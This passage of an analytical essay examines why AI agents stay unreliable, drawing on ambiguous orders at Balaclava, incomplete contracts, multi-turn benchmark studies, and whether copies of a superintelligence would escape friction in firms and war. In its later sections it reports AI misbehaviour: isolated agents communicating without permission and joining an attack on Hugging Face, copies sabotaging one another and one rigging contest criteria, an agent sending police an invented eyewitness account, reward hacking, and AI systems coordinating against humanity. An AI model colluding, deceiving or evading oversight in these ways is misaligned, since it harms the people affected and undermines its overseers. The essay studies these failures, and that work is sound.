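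The sharper disagreement is about superintelligence. The critics doubted that tests on models of this size could show anything about systems capable of taking control from people. AI companies are working hard to make models pursue difficult goals over long periods, so the critics saw no reason to expect future systems to lose track of their goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies are reducing the total number of errors without trying to change the share that is random. He expects measured trends to predict the failures of advanced systems better than thought experiments do. He added that an unintended goal is less dangerous if it varies between runs and over time than if it stays the same.

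His last point is reasonable, but the share alone doesn't show how dangerous a system is. A rare systematic error could do more harm than many random ones, and a model that hid its intentions during testing might show no bias until it was in use. The tests also needed a known right answer, so they could provide little evidence about goals that nobody had thought to measure.

For agent reliability, it is more useful to ask why errors vary more in long runs. One critic suggested that information from early in a task often loses its influence by the time the agent needs it, and proposed testing this by repeating the important instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. If it usually does, much of the variation is a problem of managing context, which developers already know how to work on. If the agent still acts differently each time after the instruction is repeated,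 better memory won't be enough to make it consistent.

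## Whether instructions can be made unambiguous

Repeating an instruction helps an agent that has lost track of it, but not if the instruction has two possible meanings. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "Please cancel my order." The shop knows that nine in ten customers in this position mean the newer order and one in ten the older. If the agent has to act at once and knows nothing else, it should cancel the newer order, and it will be wrong 10% of the time.

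No agent can do better with the same information. If it cancels the newer order with probability x, its chance of error is

0.1x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.8x,

which is lowest, at 10%, when x is 1. An agent that picked the newer order nine times out of ten, to match what customers mean, would be wrong 18% of the time. Greater intelligence can reduce the error from 18% to 10% but no further. Voting doesn't help either, because a thousand good agents would all choose the newer order and all be wrong about the same customers.

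This argument for permanent unreliability doesn't depend on how an agent works, and a person given the same request would also have a 10% chance of getting it wrong. How much it matters depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If one request in 20 is this ambiguous and the agent never errs on the rest, it fails 0.5% of the time. For the agent to reach 99.9% reliability, at most one request in 100 could be this ambiguous. Instruction-following tests mostly use checkable instructions, so their scores don't measure how common ambiguity is at work.

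But a message's ambiguity depends on what the reader knows as well as on the words, so the 10% can change. If the agent can see that the customer was looking at the older order a minute before she wrote, the odds may be quite different. A more capable agent can't get below the floor for a given body of evidence, but it may use evidence that a less capable one overlooks.

### Lord Raglan's order

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops at Balaclava captured several forts on a ridge and the British guns inside them. The British commander, Lord Raglan, was watching from high ground. According to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, he could see through his telescope that the Russians were bringing up horses and tackle to remove the guns. He ordered the cavalry in writing to move forward quickly, pursue the Russians and stop them from "carrying away the guns".

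Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was on lower ground. He defended himself in the House of Lords the following March, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. He said that he could see neither enemy nor guns, so he asked Captain Nolan, who had brought the order, where to attack. By Lucan's account, Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and replied, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!" According to the National Army Museum, the cavalry commanders could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley. About 670 men of the Light Brigade charged the battery under fire from three sides, and about 110 died.

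By "the guns", Raglan meant the British ones on the ridge, but Lucan took him to mean the Russian ones in the valley. Naming the forts would have helped and taken only a few words. Raglan later argued that an earlier order, to recover the heights, had made his meaning clear. Lucan replied that the two orders came at least half an hour apart and were unrelated. They also disagreed about the wording of the earlier order. The original told the cavalry to advance on two fronts, but Raglan's copy lacked a full stop, so it told the infantry to advance.

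However, Raglan had little reason to suspect that "the guns" was ambiguous. From where he stood, only one set of guns seemed about to leave. Rereading the order wouldn't have revealed the problem, because he would still have had the same view. To write a clear order, he needed to know what Lucan couldn't see. A customer with one purchase open on her screen may likewise not realize that the agent sees two. Sending the agent the page she is looking at would probably help more than asking her to write more carefully.

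Lucan told Nolan that the attack was useless and dangerous, but the order ended with the word "Immediate", and he said he had no opportunity to send for further instructions. He could only ask Nolan, who apparently gave him a wrong answer. Raglan told Lucan that evening that he should have used his discretion. Lucan was defending his reputation when he gave this account, and nobody could ask Nolan for his version, because a shell had killed him at the start of the charge.

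Lucan also claimed that the Russians never moved the guns that day. If he was right, even a perfectly clear order would have sent the cavalry to stop something that wasn't happening.

### Incomplete contracts

An instruction can also leave out a situation that its writer never considered. Economists study this problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines a complete contract as an enforceable agreement that specifies the reward for every action in every state of the world. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

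Nobody can foresee every such event, and writing terms for all the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Some terms would be useless because a court couldn't verify the facts they depend on, and some situations are hard to describe without ambiguity.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of the objectives people give to AI systems. In reinforcement learning, the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, plays the role of the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mistakes in the reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

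A more exact instruction can produce worse results if it covers only the part of a job that is easy to measure. Economists have pointed out that teachers paid by their students' test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary is a less precise incentive but may produce better teaching. A company that tells an agent to close as many customer complaints as possible takes a similar risk.

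People can do business with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill in many of the missing terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need a similar way to consult outside norms. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't be enough, since breaking one may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

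Agents built on language models have an advantage over that robot because they have learned about people's expectations of one another from a vast amount of text. They still miss obvious unwritten rules. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented eyewitness account. Few employees would need a written rule against that, so the failure is weak evidence for a permanent limit.

A gap in an instruction is different from an ambiguity. The customer with two orders knows which one she wants to cancel, but a buyer who has never thought about hurricanes has no intention yet, so even the most intelligent agent couldn't discover one. The buyer can decide when the hurricane comes, though, and economists have described cases where it is better to leave a gap on purpose and fill it once the parties know more. An incomplete instruction therefore matters less if the agent can come back and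 ask.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) applies this to agents that make purchases for people. Hadfield and Koh consider some mismatch between a person's preferences and an agent's choices inevitable, but they think designers can choose whether the agent fills a gap in its instructions itself or leaves the decision to the person.

### The cost of lowering the floor

An agent that doesn't have to act at once can look for more evidence or ask the customer which order she means. The table is based on three assumptions: the customer means the last order she viewed 95% of the time, an answer to a question misleads the agent 2% of the time, and errors in the answers to two differently worded questions are independent. If the two answers disagree, the agent cancels the newer order.

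| What the agent does | Wrong order cancelled | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the newer order at once | 10% | None |
| Checks which order she last viewed | 5% | A search, and access to her browsing |
| Asks once | 2% | One question and a wait |
| Asks twice | 0.4% | Two questions and a longer wait |

In this example, a clue has to be right more than 90% of the time to change the decision. If the last order viewed were the right one only 85% of the time, the newer order would still be the better guess, even when she had just viewed the older one.

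Asking is worthwhile only if mistakes cost enough. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs $50 and a question costs $2 in delay and annoyance. Acting at once, with a 10% error rate, costs $5 on average. Asking once lowers the error rate to 2%, so the average cost is $3, with $2 for the question and $1 for the remaining mistakes. A second question would cost another $2 and save less than 80 cents, so a sensible agent would stop after the first. If a mistake cost less than $25, the agent should accept the 10% error rate and act without asking.

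Ambiguity therefore usually sets a practical limit on how far an agent's error rate can fall. That minimum should be lowest where mistakes do the most harm, because more checking is worthwhile there. The exception is work where delay is also very harmful, as Lucan believed it was at Balaclava.

An agent can also learn a customer's habits. After a year it may know that she usually means the newer order, but it has to keep personal data to learn this, and it will be wrong when she means something else. Small errors can add up when a choice depends on many preferences. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf. In the model, if enough traits matter, a person does better meeting two candidates than letting an imperfect clone search among infinitely many.

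Sometimes one action suits both readings of an instruction. The agent could put both orders on hold and cancel one when the customer replies, which delays the order she wants but does nothing irreversible. Such an action isn't always available. Lucan, for example, ridiculed the idea that he could have advanced slowly under crossfire and then halted without attacking.

Frequent questions also reduce an agent's autonomy. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking questions in proportion to the length of the work or risk catastrophe. An agent that remembers the answers may need to ask less often when the same questions recur. But a company that has to answer 200 questions during a job may prefer to do the job itself.

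### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models cope with this. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named it an outstanding paper. The researchers took 600 complete instructions from tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic and writing, and split each into several pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested models weren't told that more information would follow.

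In one example, a user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

Laban and colleagues found that 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original score, so rewording the instruction to split it up explained little of the loss. Scores also varied much more between runs. The gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores over ten runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%. Setting the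 temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap to about 3 points with complete instructions, but the gap was still about 30 points when the instructions came in pieces.

All of this loss is avoidable, because by the end the user has provided every fact the model needs. The models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their earlier answers. When the user repeated all the information in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it achieved with complete instructions at the start. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

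*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, as many real users would. It reports that rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clearer recovers much of the loss. Laban and colleagues think their test understates the problem, because real conversations can go off course or end before the user has given all the information. Both points seem right, so the 39% is a poor estimate of how often real conversations fail, but it is good evidence that models don't wait for information they need.

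Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% in a retest by Laban's team, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.19 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a model that does well on clear tasks won't necessarily do well on unclear ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that in a similar test of systems that look up documents, rewording alone caused much of the loss for some systems.

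Li and colleagues also tested the effect of a model's own earlier replies by replacing all but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, this fixed 51% of the failed conversations but spoiled 15% of the successful ones, so removing all the earlier replies is too crude a remedy. The change helped most with tool calls and did harm in programming, perhaps because earlier replies there contained useful drafts.

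Training can reduce the loss considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions given in pieces, and calls this kind of failure "largely closeable". *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded a model both for correct answers and for declining to answer when it lacked information. Its score rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and its rate of appropriate abstention from 33.5% to 73.4%. Both results favour the engineering view, although the researchers trained their models specifically for this kind of test.

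### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't noticed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign of noticing a problem. Stating an assumption is a sensible compromise when the work is easy to redo, because it avoids a wait and gives the user a chance to object. It would do little good if the agent had already issued an irreversible refund.

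An agent shouldn't ask about everything, so a good test has to include clear instructions as well as vague ones. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. The agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. It missed about one vague instruction in seven and must have asked needlessly about at least 16% of the clear ones. If an agent missed one ambiguous cancellation in seven and asked once about the others, it would cancel the wrong order about 3% of the time, compared with 2% if it always asked.

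On longer tasks, an agent has more opportunities to ask questions and can lose more work if it asks too late. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the instructions for such tasks and lets agents question a simulated user. It measures how much performance the agents lose and recover, how much each question contributes, and how their behaviour changes when they believe asking has a downside. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that models differ widely in strategy on LHAW's 285 tasks, and that another test, HiL-Bench, penalizes both unnecessary questions and failures to seek help. *AM-Bench* (2026) separates unclear goals, context and constraints, and distinguishes ambiguous from missing information. This last distinction is useful because Lucan's order was ambiguous, whereas the contract for the peas lacked a term.

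The user may also be unable to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details matter most in software tasks and which questions a simulated user can answer. It warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant material. An agent building an invoicing program might ask what should happen when a customer pays twice, and find that nobody at the company has decided. The agent can wait for a decision, or choose a rule, report it clearly and make it easy to change.

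## Whether copies of a superintelligence would escape friction

An agent that asks a person a question has to wait for someone who sees the work differently and may not know the answer. Copies of one model seem to communicate more easily with each other, because they probably mean the same things by the same words. Some writers therefore expect organizations of copies to avoid most of the misunderstandings, rivalries and delays that slow human organizations.

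### The argument from copies

Dwarkesh Patel gives a detailed version of the argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and answer every customer.

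Copying a model copies its skills, including judgement that nobody has ever written down, so a company could fill every post with a copy of its best engineer. Patel also expects the copies to share the company's aims. That would remove the principal-agent problem, which arises when people hired to act for someone else partly act in their own interests. Copies might also communicate without words, by exchanging latent representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network passes between its layers. A central model could send out specialized versions of itself and absorb what they learn. Patel concludes that there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

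He presents the essay as loose speculation and is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work. He also acknowledges that a firm that runs as a single mind would still need profits and losses to correct its plans, and that its shareholders would know far less than the machines working for them. In a footnote, he suggests that copies may do better to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what matters. But the sender could leave out something important, so using discrete symbols would bring back some of the miscommunication.

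*Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) applies a similar idea to armies. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field that matters. In theory, such a mind would suffer almost no friction as it approached perfect knowledge and perfect calculation. Compagnoni accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible, since any description of a complex situation differs somewhat from the situation itself, but still expects a superintelligence to have negligible friction compared with people.

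Other writers assume less. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the premise that AI systems coordinate against humanity and asks whether they could win. He argues that a hostile population of AI systems about as large as humanity would threaten civilization even if each had only human-like skills. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow machinery and software may hold them back. Numbers and speed would make copies formidable, but would not prevent them from misunderstanding one another.

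### Sources of friction

Clausewitz used the word "friction" for what separates real war from war on paper. Copying a reliable model would affect some sources of friction much more than others.

| Source | Example | What reliable copies would change |
|---|---|---|
| Individual failure | An exhausted officer overlooks an order | Most of it would disappear |
| Misread orders | "The guns" means different guns to two people | Copies would misread less, but could share blind spots |
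| Dispersed knowledge | Only the unit at the bridge knows it has collapsed | News would travel faster, within limits |
| Chance | A storm grounds the aircraft | Storms would still come, but copies could replan sooner |
| The opponent | The enemy hides, lies or attacks early | Reliability alone would change little |

The argument that copies would escape friction is strongest where friction comes from individual failure. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, describes the last night of the ground war against Iraq in 1991. An American corps failed to capture a road junction that General Schwarzkopf, the overall American commander, wanted, and it stopped moving hours before the offensive officially ended. Many of its leading officers had hardly slept in four days. Watts compares this with the American Civil War, in which Confederate soldiers could reportedly stand almost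 anything for four days but nearly always cracked on the fifth. He takes the similarity as a sign that the limit is biological, and he doubts that technology can remove it while people do the fighting.

Copies of a model need no sleep and have no bodies to protect. Some models do have a weakness somewhat like fatigue, because they make more mistakes when their context is full of earlier ones. Unlike a tired officer, though, a copy can be restarted with a clean context.

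Copies might also misread fewer orders. At Balaclava, Lord Lucan mistook which guns he was being told to attack, and a copy could prevent that kind of mistake by sending its view of the battlefield along with the order. However, if the sender has overlooked something, a copy that thinks the same way is likely to overlook it too, whereas a human subordinate with a different background may notice and object.

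### Identical weights and different contexts

Two copies of a model share the knowledge their weights hold from training, but what they know differs as soon as they read different things. If one watches a harbour while the other reads a supplier's emails, each has facts the other lacks, and they may reasonably reach different conclusions about what to do next.

The economist Friedrich Hayek based his 1945 argument against central planning on this kind of difference. Good decisions depend on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which truck is travelling half empty or which shop has spare stock. Hayek thought nobody could collect all of it in one mind, so the people on the spot should decide.

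Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both obstacles behind this conclusion. It turns more local knowledge into data that can be transmitted, and it lets a central decision-maker process more data. One of their early examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

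Their model shows how much depends on processing. Suppose a company has N branches and its headquarters can handle K of them at once. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a branch manager's effort, and α the share of that value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. If the branches are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

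λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and an α of 0.5, a headquarters needs a λ above 1.51 if it can handle all the branches, and above 15.1 if it can handle only ten. These numbers don't apply to copies that share their owner's aims, because the formula describes managers who work harder when they own more, and ownership shouldn't affect how hard such copies work. But a central copy, like a headquarters, needs the capacity to process what the others report.

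That capacity could easily run out. Suppose 10,000 copies each produce 100,000 tokens of observations and messages a day, or a billion tokens in total. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the largest contexts at about a million tokens. A central copy would have to read everything in 1,000 batches, or read summaries a thousandth as long as the originals. Direct contact among the copies would be harder still, because 10,000 links are enough to connect every copy to a centre, but almost 100 million are needed for every copy to report to every other.

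Larger contexts will ease the problem, and latent representations might carry more per message than words, but a receiving copy would still have to find what matters in them. Summaries lose facts, as when compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction not to delete her email. A superintelligence would presumably write better summaries, but it can't always know which details will matter later.

Patel's own plan also makes the copies less alike. He expects companies to train specialists from the central model, since a model that repairs drains doesn't need advanced physics. The specialists could share a lot of general knowledge, because storing facts takes few resources. But their weights would differ, so a model that sent its internal states to another would no longer be sending them to an exact copy.

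Distance adds another difficulty. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that signals can't travel faster than light, that links can fail, and that a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react. They also expect machines to meet situations that no plan foresaw, so local agents may need authority to act on their own. They think such cases will make up a shrinking part of the economy, but that local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent times. War is turbulent, and an opponent will try to cut the links, so Hayek's argument seems likely to hold longer for armies than for cookie shops.

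### What happens when copies work together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of agents, most of them built on a single model. The results can't settle Patel's claim, because the agents exchanged text rather than internal states and none was a superintelligence, but they show which problems persist among copies of today's models.

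The copies worked well together when they hardly depended on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a shared forum to coordinate and check each other's findings. A group built on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they had a smaller computing budget and searched a narrower part of the code. Within that part, the group and the separate agents found roughly as many flaws for the same amount of computing. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The agents in the group had built their own tools and specialized, so cooperation more clearly affected which flaws they found than how efficiently they found them.

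Shared work was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes merged into the common program fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 completed a high share of its changes while its agents really shared files. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor.

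Some of the trouble came from the copies being too similar. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the program. When Anthropic asked agents to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures. In one run of another test, agents competing for limited computing capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

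A harness could easily fix a name clash by giving every copy a number and a rule about who goes first. The flood of requests is harder to prevent, because someone has to foresee that a reasonable choice for one copy will be ruinous when all of them make it. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on common rules, but says the forum's success depends on the model, the prompt and the agents' motives. It also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than in these tests because their contexts will differ.

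Similarity can help when the best choice for one copy is also the best for the group. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each was told to maximize its own profit. They soon agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed their direct communication channels, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. This supports Patel's view that copies may need little conversation to act together. Agents outside such games can also coordinate without being told to. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated but communicated without permission in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

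Another experiment tested whether copies could pool what they knew. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 trials per model, groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

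The single agent's result shows that the groups failed because they didn't share or use the facts, not because the choice was too hard. This favours Patel in one respect, because if copies could merge what they knew, four of them should do as well as the one that knew everything. It also shows that most current models are far from merging what they know by conversation. Mythos 5's large lead suggests that better models may close much of the gap, at least when the facts fit easily into one context.

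Patel's claim about shared aims has less support. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 four-hour trials for each model. The copies soon mistook one another for saboteurs and began to interfere with each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the trials ended in a truce. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy shutting out the others or with no settlement. Even with the two Mythos models, the copies sometimes made peace only after one had won by force.

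In several trials, Mythos 5 copies agreed to settle the dispute with a performance contest, and one copy looked for criteria that would appear neutral but favour its own language. Copies with identical weights can therefore have different aims, because their aims also come from their instructions. Three incompatible orders caused this conflict, and a careful commander would avoid giving them. But a commander of 10,000 copies has to give them different jobs, and some of these will compete for the same fuel, computers or time.

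Anthropic says its results give no reason to think that these failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own. The second point matters for forecasts about superintelligence, because a developer probably can't rely on general capability to supply every skill that cooperation requires. Mythos 5 did best at both pooling facts and making peace, but Sonnet 5 handled shared files better than the Mythos model in that test.

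### Small faults and force-wide faults

Even if copies cooperated well, they would make some mistakes. If 10,000 copies each received 100 orders a day and misread one order in 10,000, an excellent rate by current standards, together they would misread about 100 orders a day.

If the errors are independent, the force misreads an average of 100 of its million orders a day. Each misreading affects one copy. The daily total would stay between 70 and 130 nearly every day, so the force could keep reserves and plan for the losses.

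If all the copies instead receive the same orders and always misread the same ones, the average number of misreadings per day is unchanged, but most days have none. About once every 100 days, all 10,000 copies misread the same order. The table also shows mixtures of the two cases, with the same average error rate.

| Misreadings shared by the whole force | Local faults a day | Average time between force-wide faults | Chance of a force-wide fault in 4 days | Chance in 100 days |
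|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No such faults | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 99 | 27 years | 0.04% | 1% |
| 10% | 90 | 2.7 years | 0.4% | 10% |
| All | 0 | 100 days | 4% | 63% |

A hundred local faults may do little damage if each copy's work is separate, though one of them could still be an irreversible error. A fault shared by every copy is much harder to recover from, because nobody is left to take over. Asking another copy to check the order doesn't help either, because it would misread the order in the same way and confirm the mistake.

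Real copies would fall between the two extremes. Their orders and contexts would differ, so some of their errors would be independent, but language models already share many errors in tests of voting. The overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict how such a force would perform. A force whose copies independently misread one order in 1,000 has 1,000 small faults a day, but it may still be safer than one whose copies misread a tenth as many orders but always do so together.

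Builders could make the copies less likely to share errors by giving them different information, methods or training. Each of these differences also makes the copies more likely to disagree or misunderstand one another, which weakens Patel's argument because it depends on the copies being nearly the same. A group could keep most copies identical and add a few very different checkers, but it would then have to decide whom to believe when a checker objects.

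### Chance and the opponent

Reliable copies can't prevent a storm, a broken axle or an unlucky shot. They can notice such events sooner and change their plans faster, but some of the information they need doesn't exist yet.

Watts makes this point with Hayek's idea that knowledge is scattered across time as well as space, which he applies to war. At the end of the 1991 war, coalition commanders didn't know whether they had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening the country's neighbours again. They got an answer only in October 1994, when Guard units with surviving tanks moved toward Kuwait. Better sensors could have counted the tanks in 1991, but they couldn't have shown what Iraq's government would decide to do with them three years later. A superintelligence might forecast that decision better than people did, but its forecast could still be wrong.

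Another part of Watts's case applies less well to copies. He argues that friction will last because military units depend on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. For example, pilots who often fly together learn how the others react in an emergency. They build up this knowledge slowly and can't pass it on directly. Copying a model's weights copies the tacit knowledge it gained in training, even if nobody can describe it. The copies would only need to share what each one learns on the job.

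War also involves an opponent who tries to make things go wrong. The defence website War on the Rocks describes friction as a condition that arises from the clash itself, which suggests that improving one side's machinery can't remove all of it. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020), an article by an American Air Force pilot, gives four reasons why AI may even increase the confusion of war. New technology leads armies to demand more of each soldier, machines interpret people's behaviour differently, decisions have to come faster, and deception gets easier.

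The first of these would hardly affect a force without soldiers, but the other three could. Hughes describes a war game by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which human players pulled back to calm the situation and machines tended to treat the retreat as an opportunity to advance. This example is dated, because today's language models have learned far more about human motives than the systems Hughes had in mind. His point about speed is less dated, because a fast machine that misjudges a retreat can act before anyone corrects it.

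Deception is especially dangerous to identical copies because they all share the same weaknesses. Hughes recalls that a few strips of tape made a driverless car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and that some paint made a program identify a toy turtle as a rifle. An opponent who captures a copy, or watches enough of them, could find a misreading that would otherwise occur once in 100 days and cause it on the day of an attack. The table's odds apply only when nobody is choosing the timing of misreadings.

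Anthropic's experiments give some idea of how well models resist lies. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent's instructions didn't mention that any source might lie. Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5's result is encouraging, but the lying source followed a script and didn't adapt to what the agent believed.

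Trust among copies creates a similar problem. A group pooling scattered facts has to believe a single member who contradicts the rest, but it sometimes has to reject that member to resist deception. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more trusting or more suspicious would fix one failure and worsen the other. Merging would make deception more harmful, since a central model that absorbs everything its copies learn would also absorb what an enemy had planted in one of them.

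*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a broader reason for doubt. It argues that AI has succeeded in business, where data is plentiful and people broadly agree on what they want. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and people disagree about their aims. The article revives the computer scientist David Parnas's objections to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The programme's software would have had to work the first time, against weapons whose behaviour the enemy could change that same day. Programmers had repaired other military software in the field, but a war of 30 to 90 minutes would have left them no time to do so.

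Part of this argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because the article treats judgement as a human task and dismisses machines with general intelligence as science fiction. A superintelligent system would by definition have good judgement, and it might repair its own plans in the middle of a battle, as those programmers once did. Parnas's objection to untested systems is harder to answer. Ten thousand copies can rehearse against one another millions of times, but they would be practising against opponents that think the way they do.

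Several military writers base their forecasts on human limits. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* expects friction to last as long as people take part in war, and Watts says much the same of human frailties and purposes. *1+1 ≠ 2* describes "digital friction", the resistance that carefully engineered algorithms meet in the chaos of battle. Predictions that depend on human weakness are weak evidence about a force without people. The arguments from hidden intentions, future events and an adapting enemy do apply to such a force, and they are the best reasons to reject the idea that it would be free of friction.

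### How much friction an advantage allows

The consequences for the copies depend on the sense in which unreliability is lasting. If some error is permanent in principle, a superintelligence would still make mistakes, but they could be so rare that they would hardly affect an army. There is a stronger case that friction as a whole is permanent in principle, because chance and an opponent would cause it even if no copy ever made a mistake. But that case is about war, and it doesn't establish a minimum error rate for the agents.

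If the limit is the time and effort that reliability takes, copies would still have to check their work, ask questions and wait. They might have time for a great deal of this. A copy that worked 50 times as fast as a person, which is within Amodei's range, could spend 90% of its time on checking and still finish five times as soon. Its speed would help little while it waited for a truck, a factory or a person's reply.

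If the limit comes from an architecture, new designs could remove it. Most of Anthropic's results show limits of this kind, because they come from agents that have separate contexts and communicate in text. Sharing internal states might prevent the failure to pool facts. Shared errors come from a different design choice, using one model for every job, and builders could reduce them by training several dissimilar models. Those models would understand each other less easily than copies do, so builders would lose some of what made copies attractive.

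None of these limits would stop copies from having an advantage. Watts argues that the difference between the two sides' friction at each moment matters most in combat. He judges that the winning side in the 1991 war suffered about as much friction as the Germans did when they conquered France in 1940. Both won quickly because their opponents had more friction or could do less about it. A force of copies would likewise only need to misread fewer orders, recover sooner or decide faster than the people it faces. In Karnofsky's argument, copies wouldn't even need less friction than people, because a population of them as large as humanity could be dangerous with ordinary human friction.

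The condition "at each moment" matters, however, because a force whose errors are all shared may have far less friction than its opponent for three months, then far more on the day when every unit misreads the same order. In the example above, the chance of such a day is about 4% over a four-day campaign like the ground war of 1991, and a commander might accept that risk. Over 100 days it is 63%. Human defenders would therefore gain the most from surviving the first weeks and from learning which mistakes the copies share before one happens by accident.
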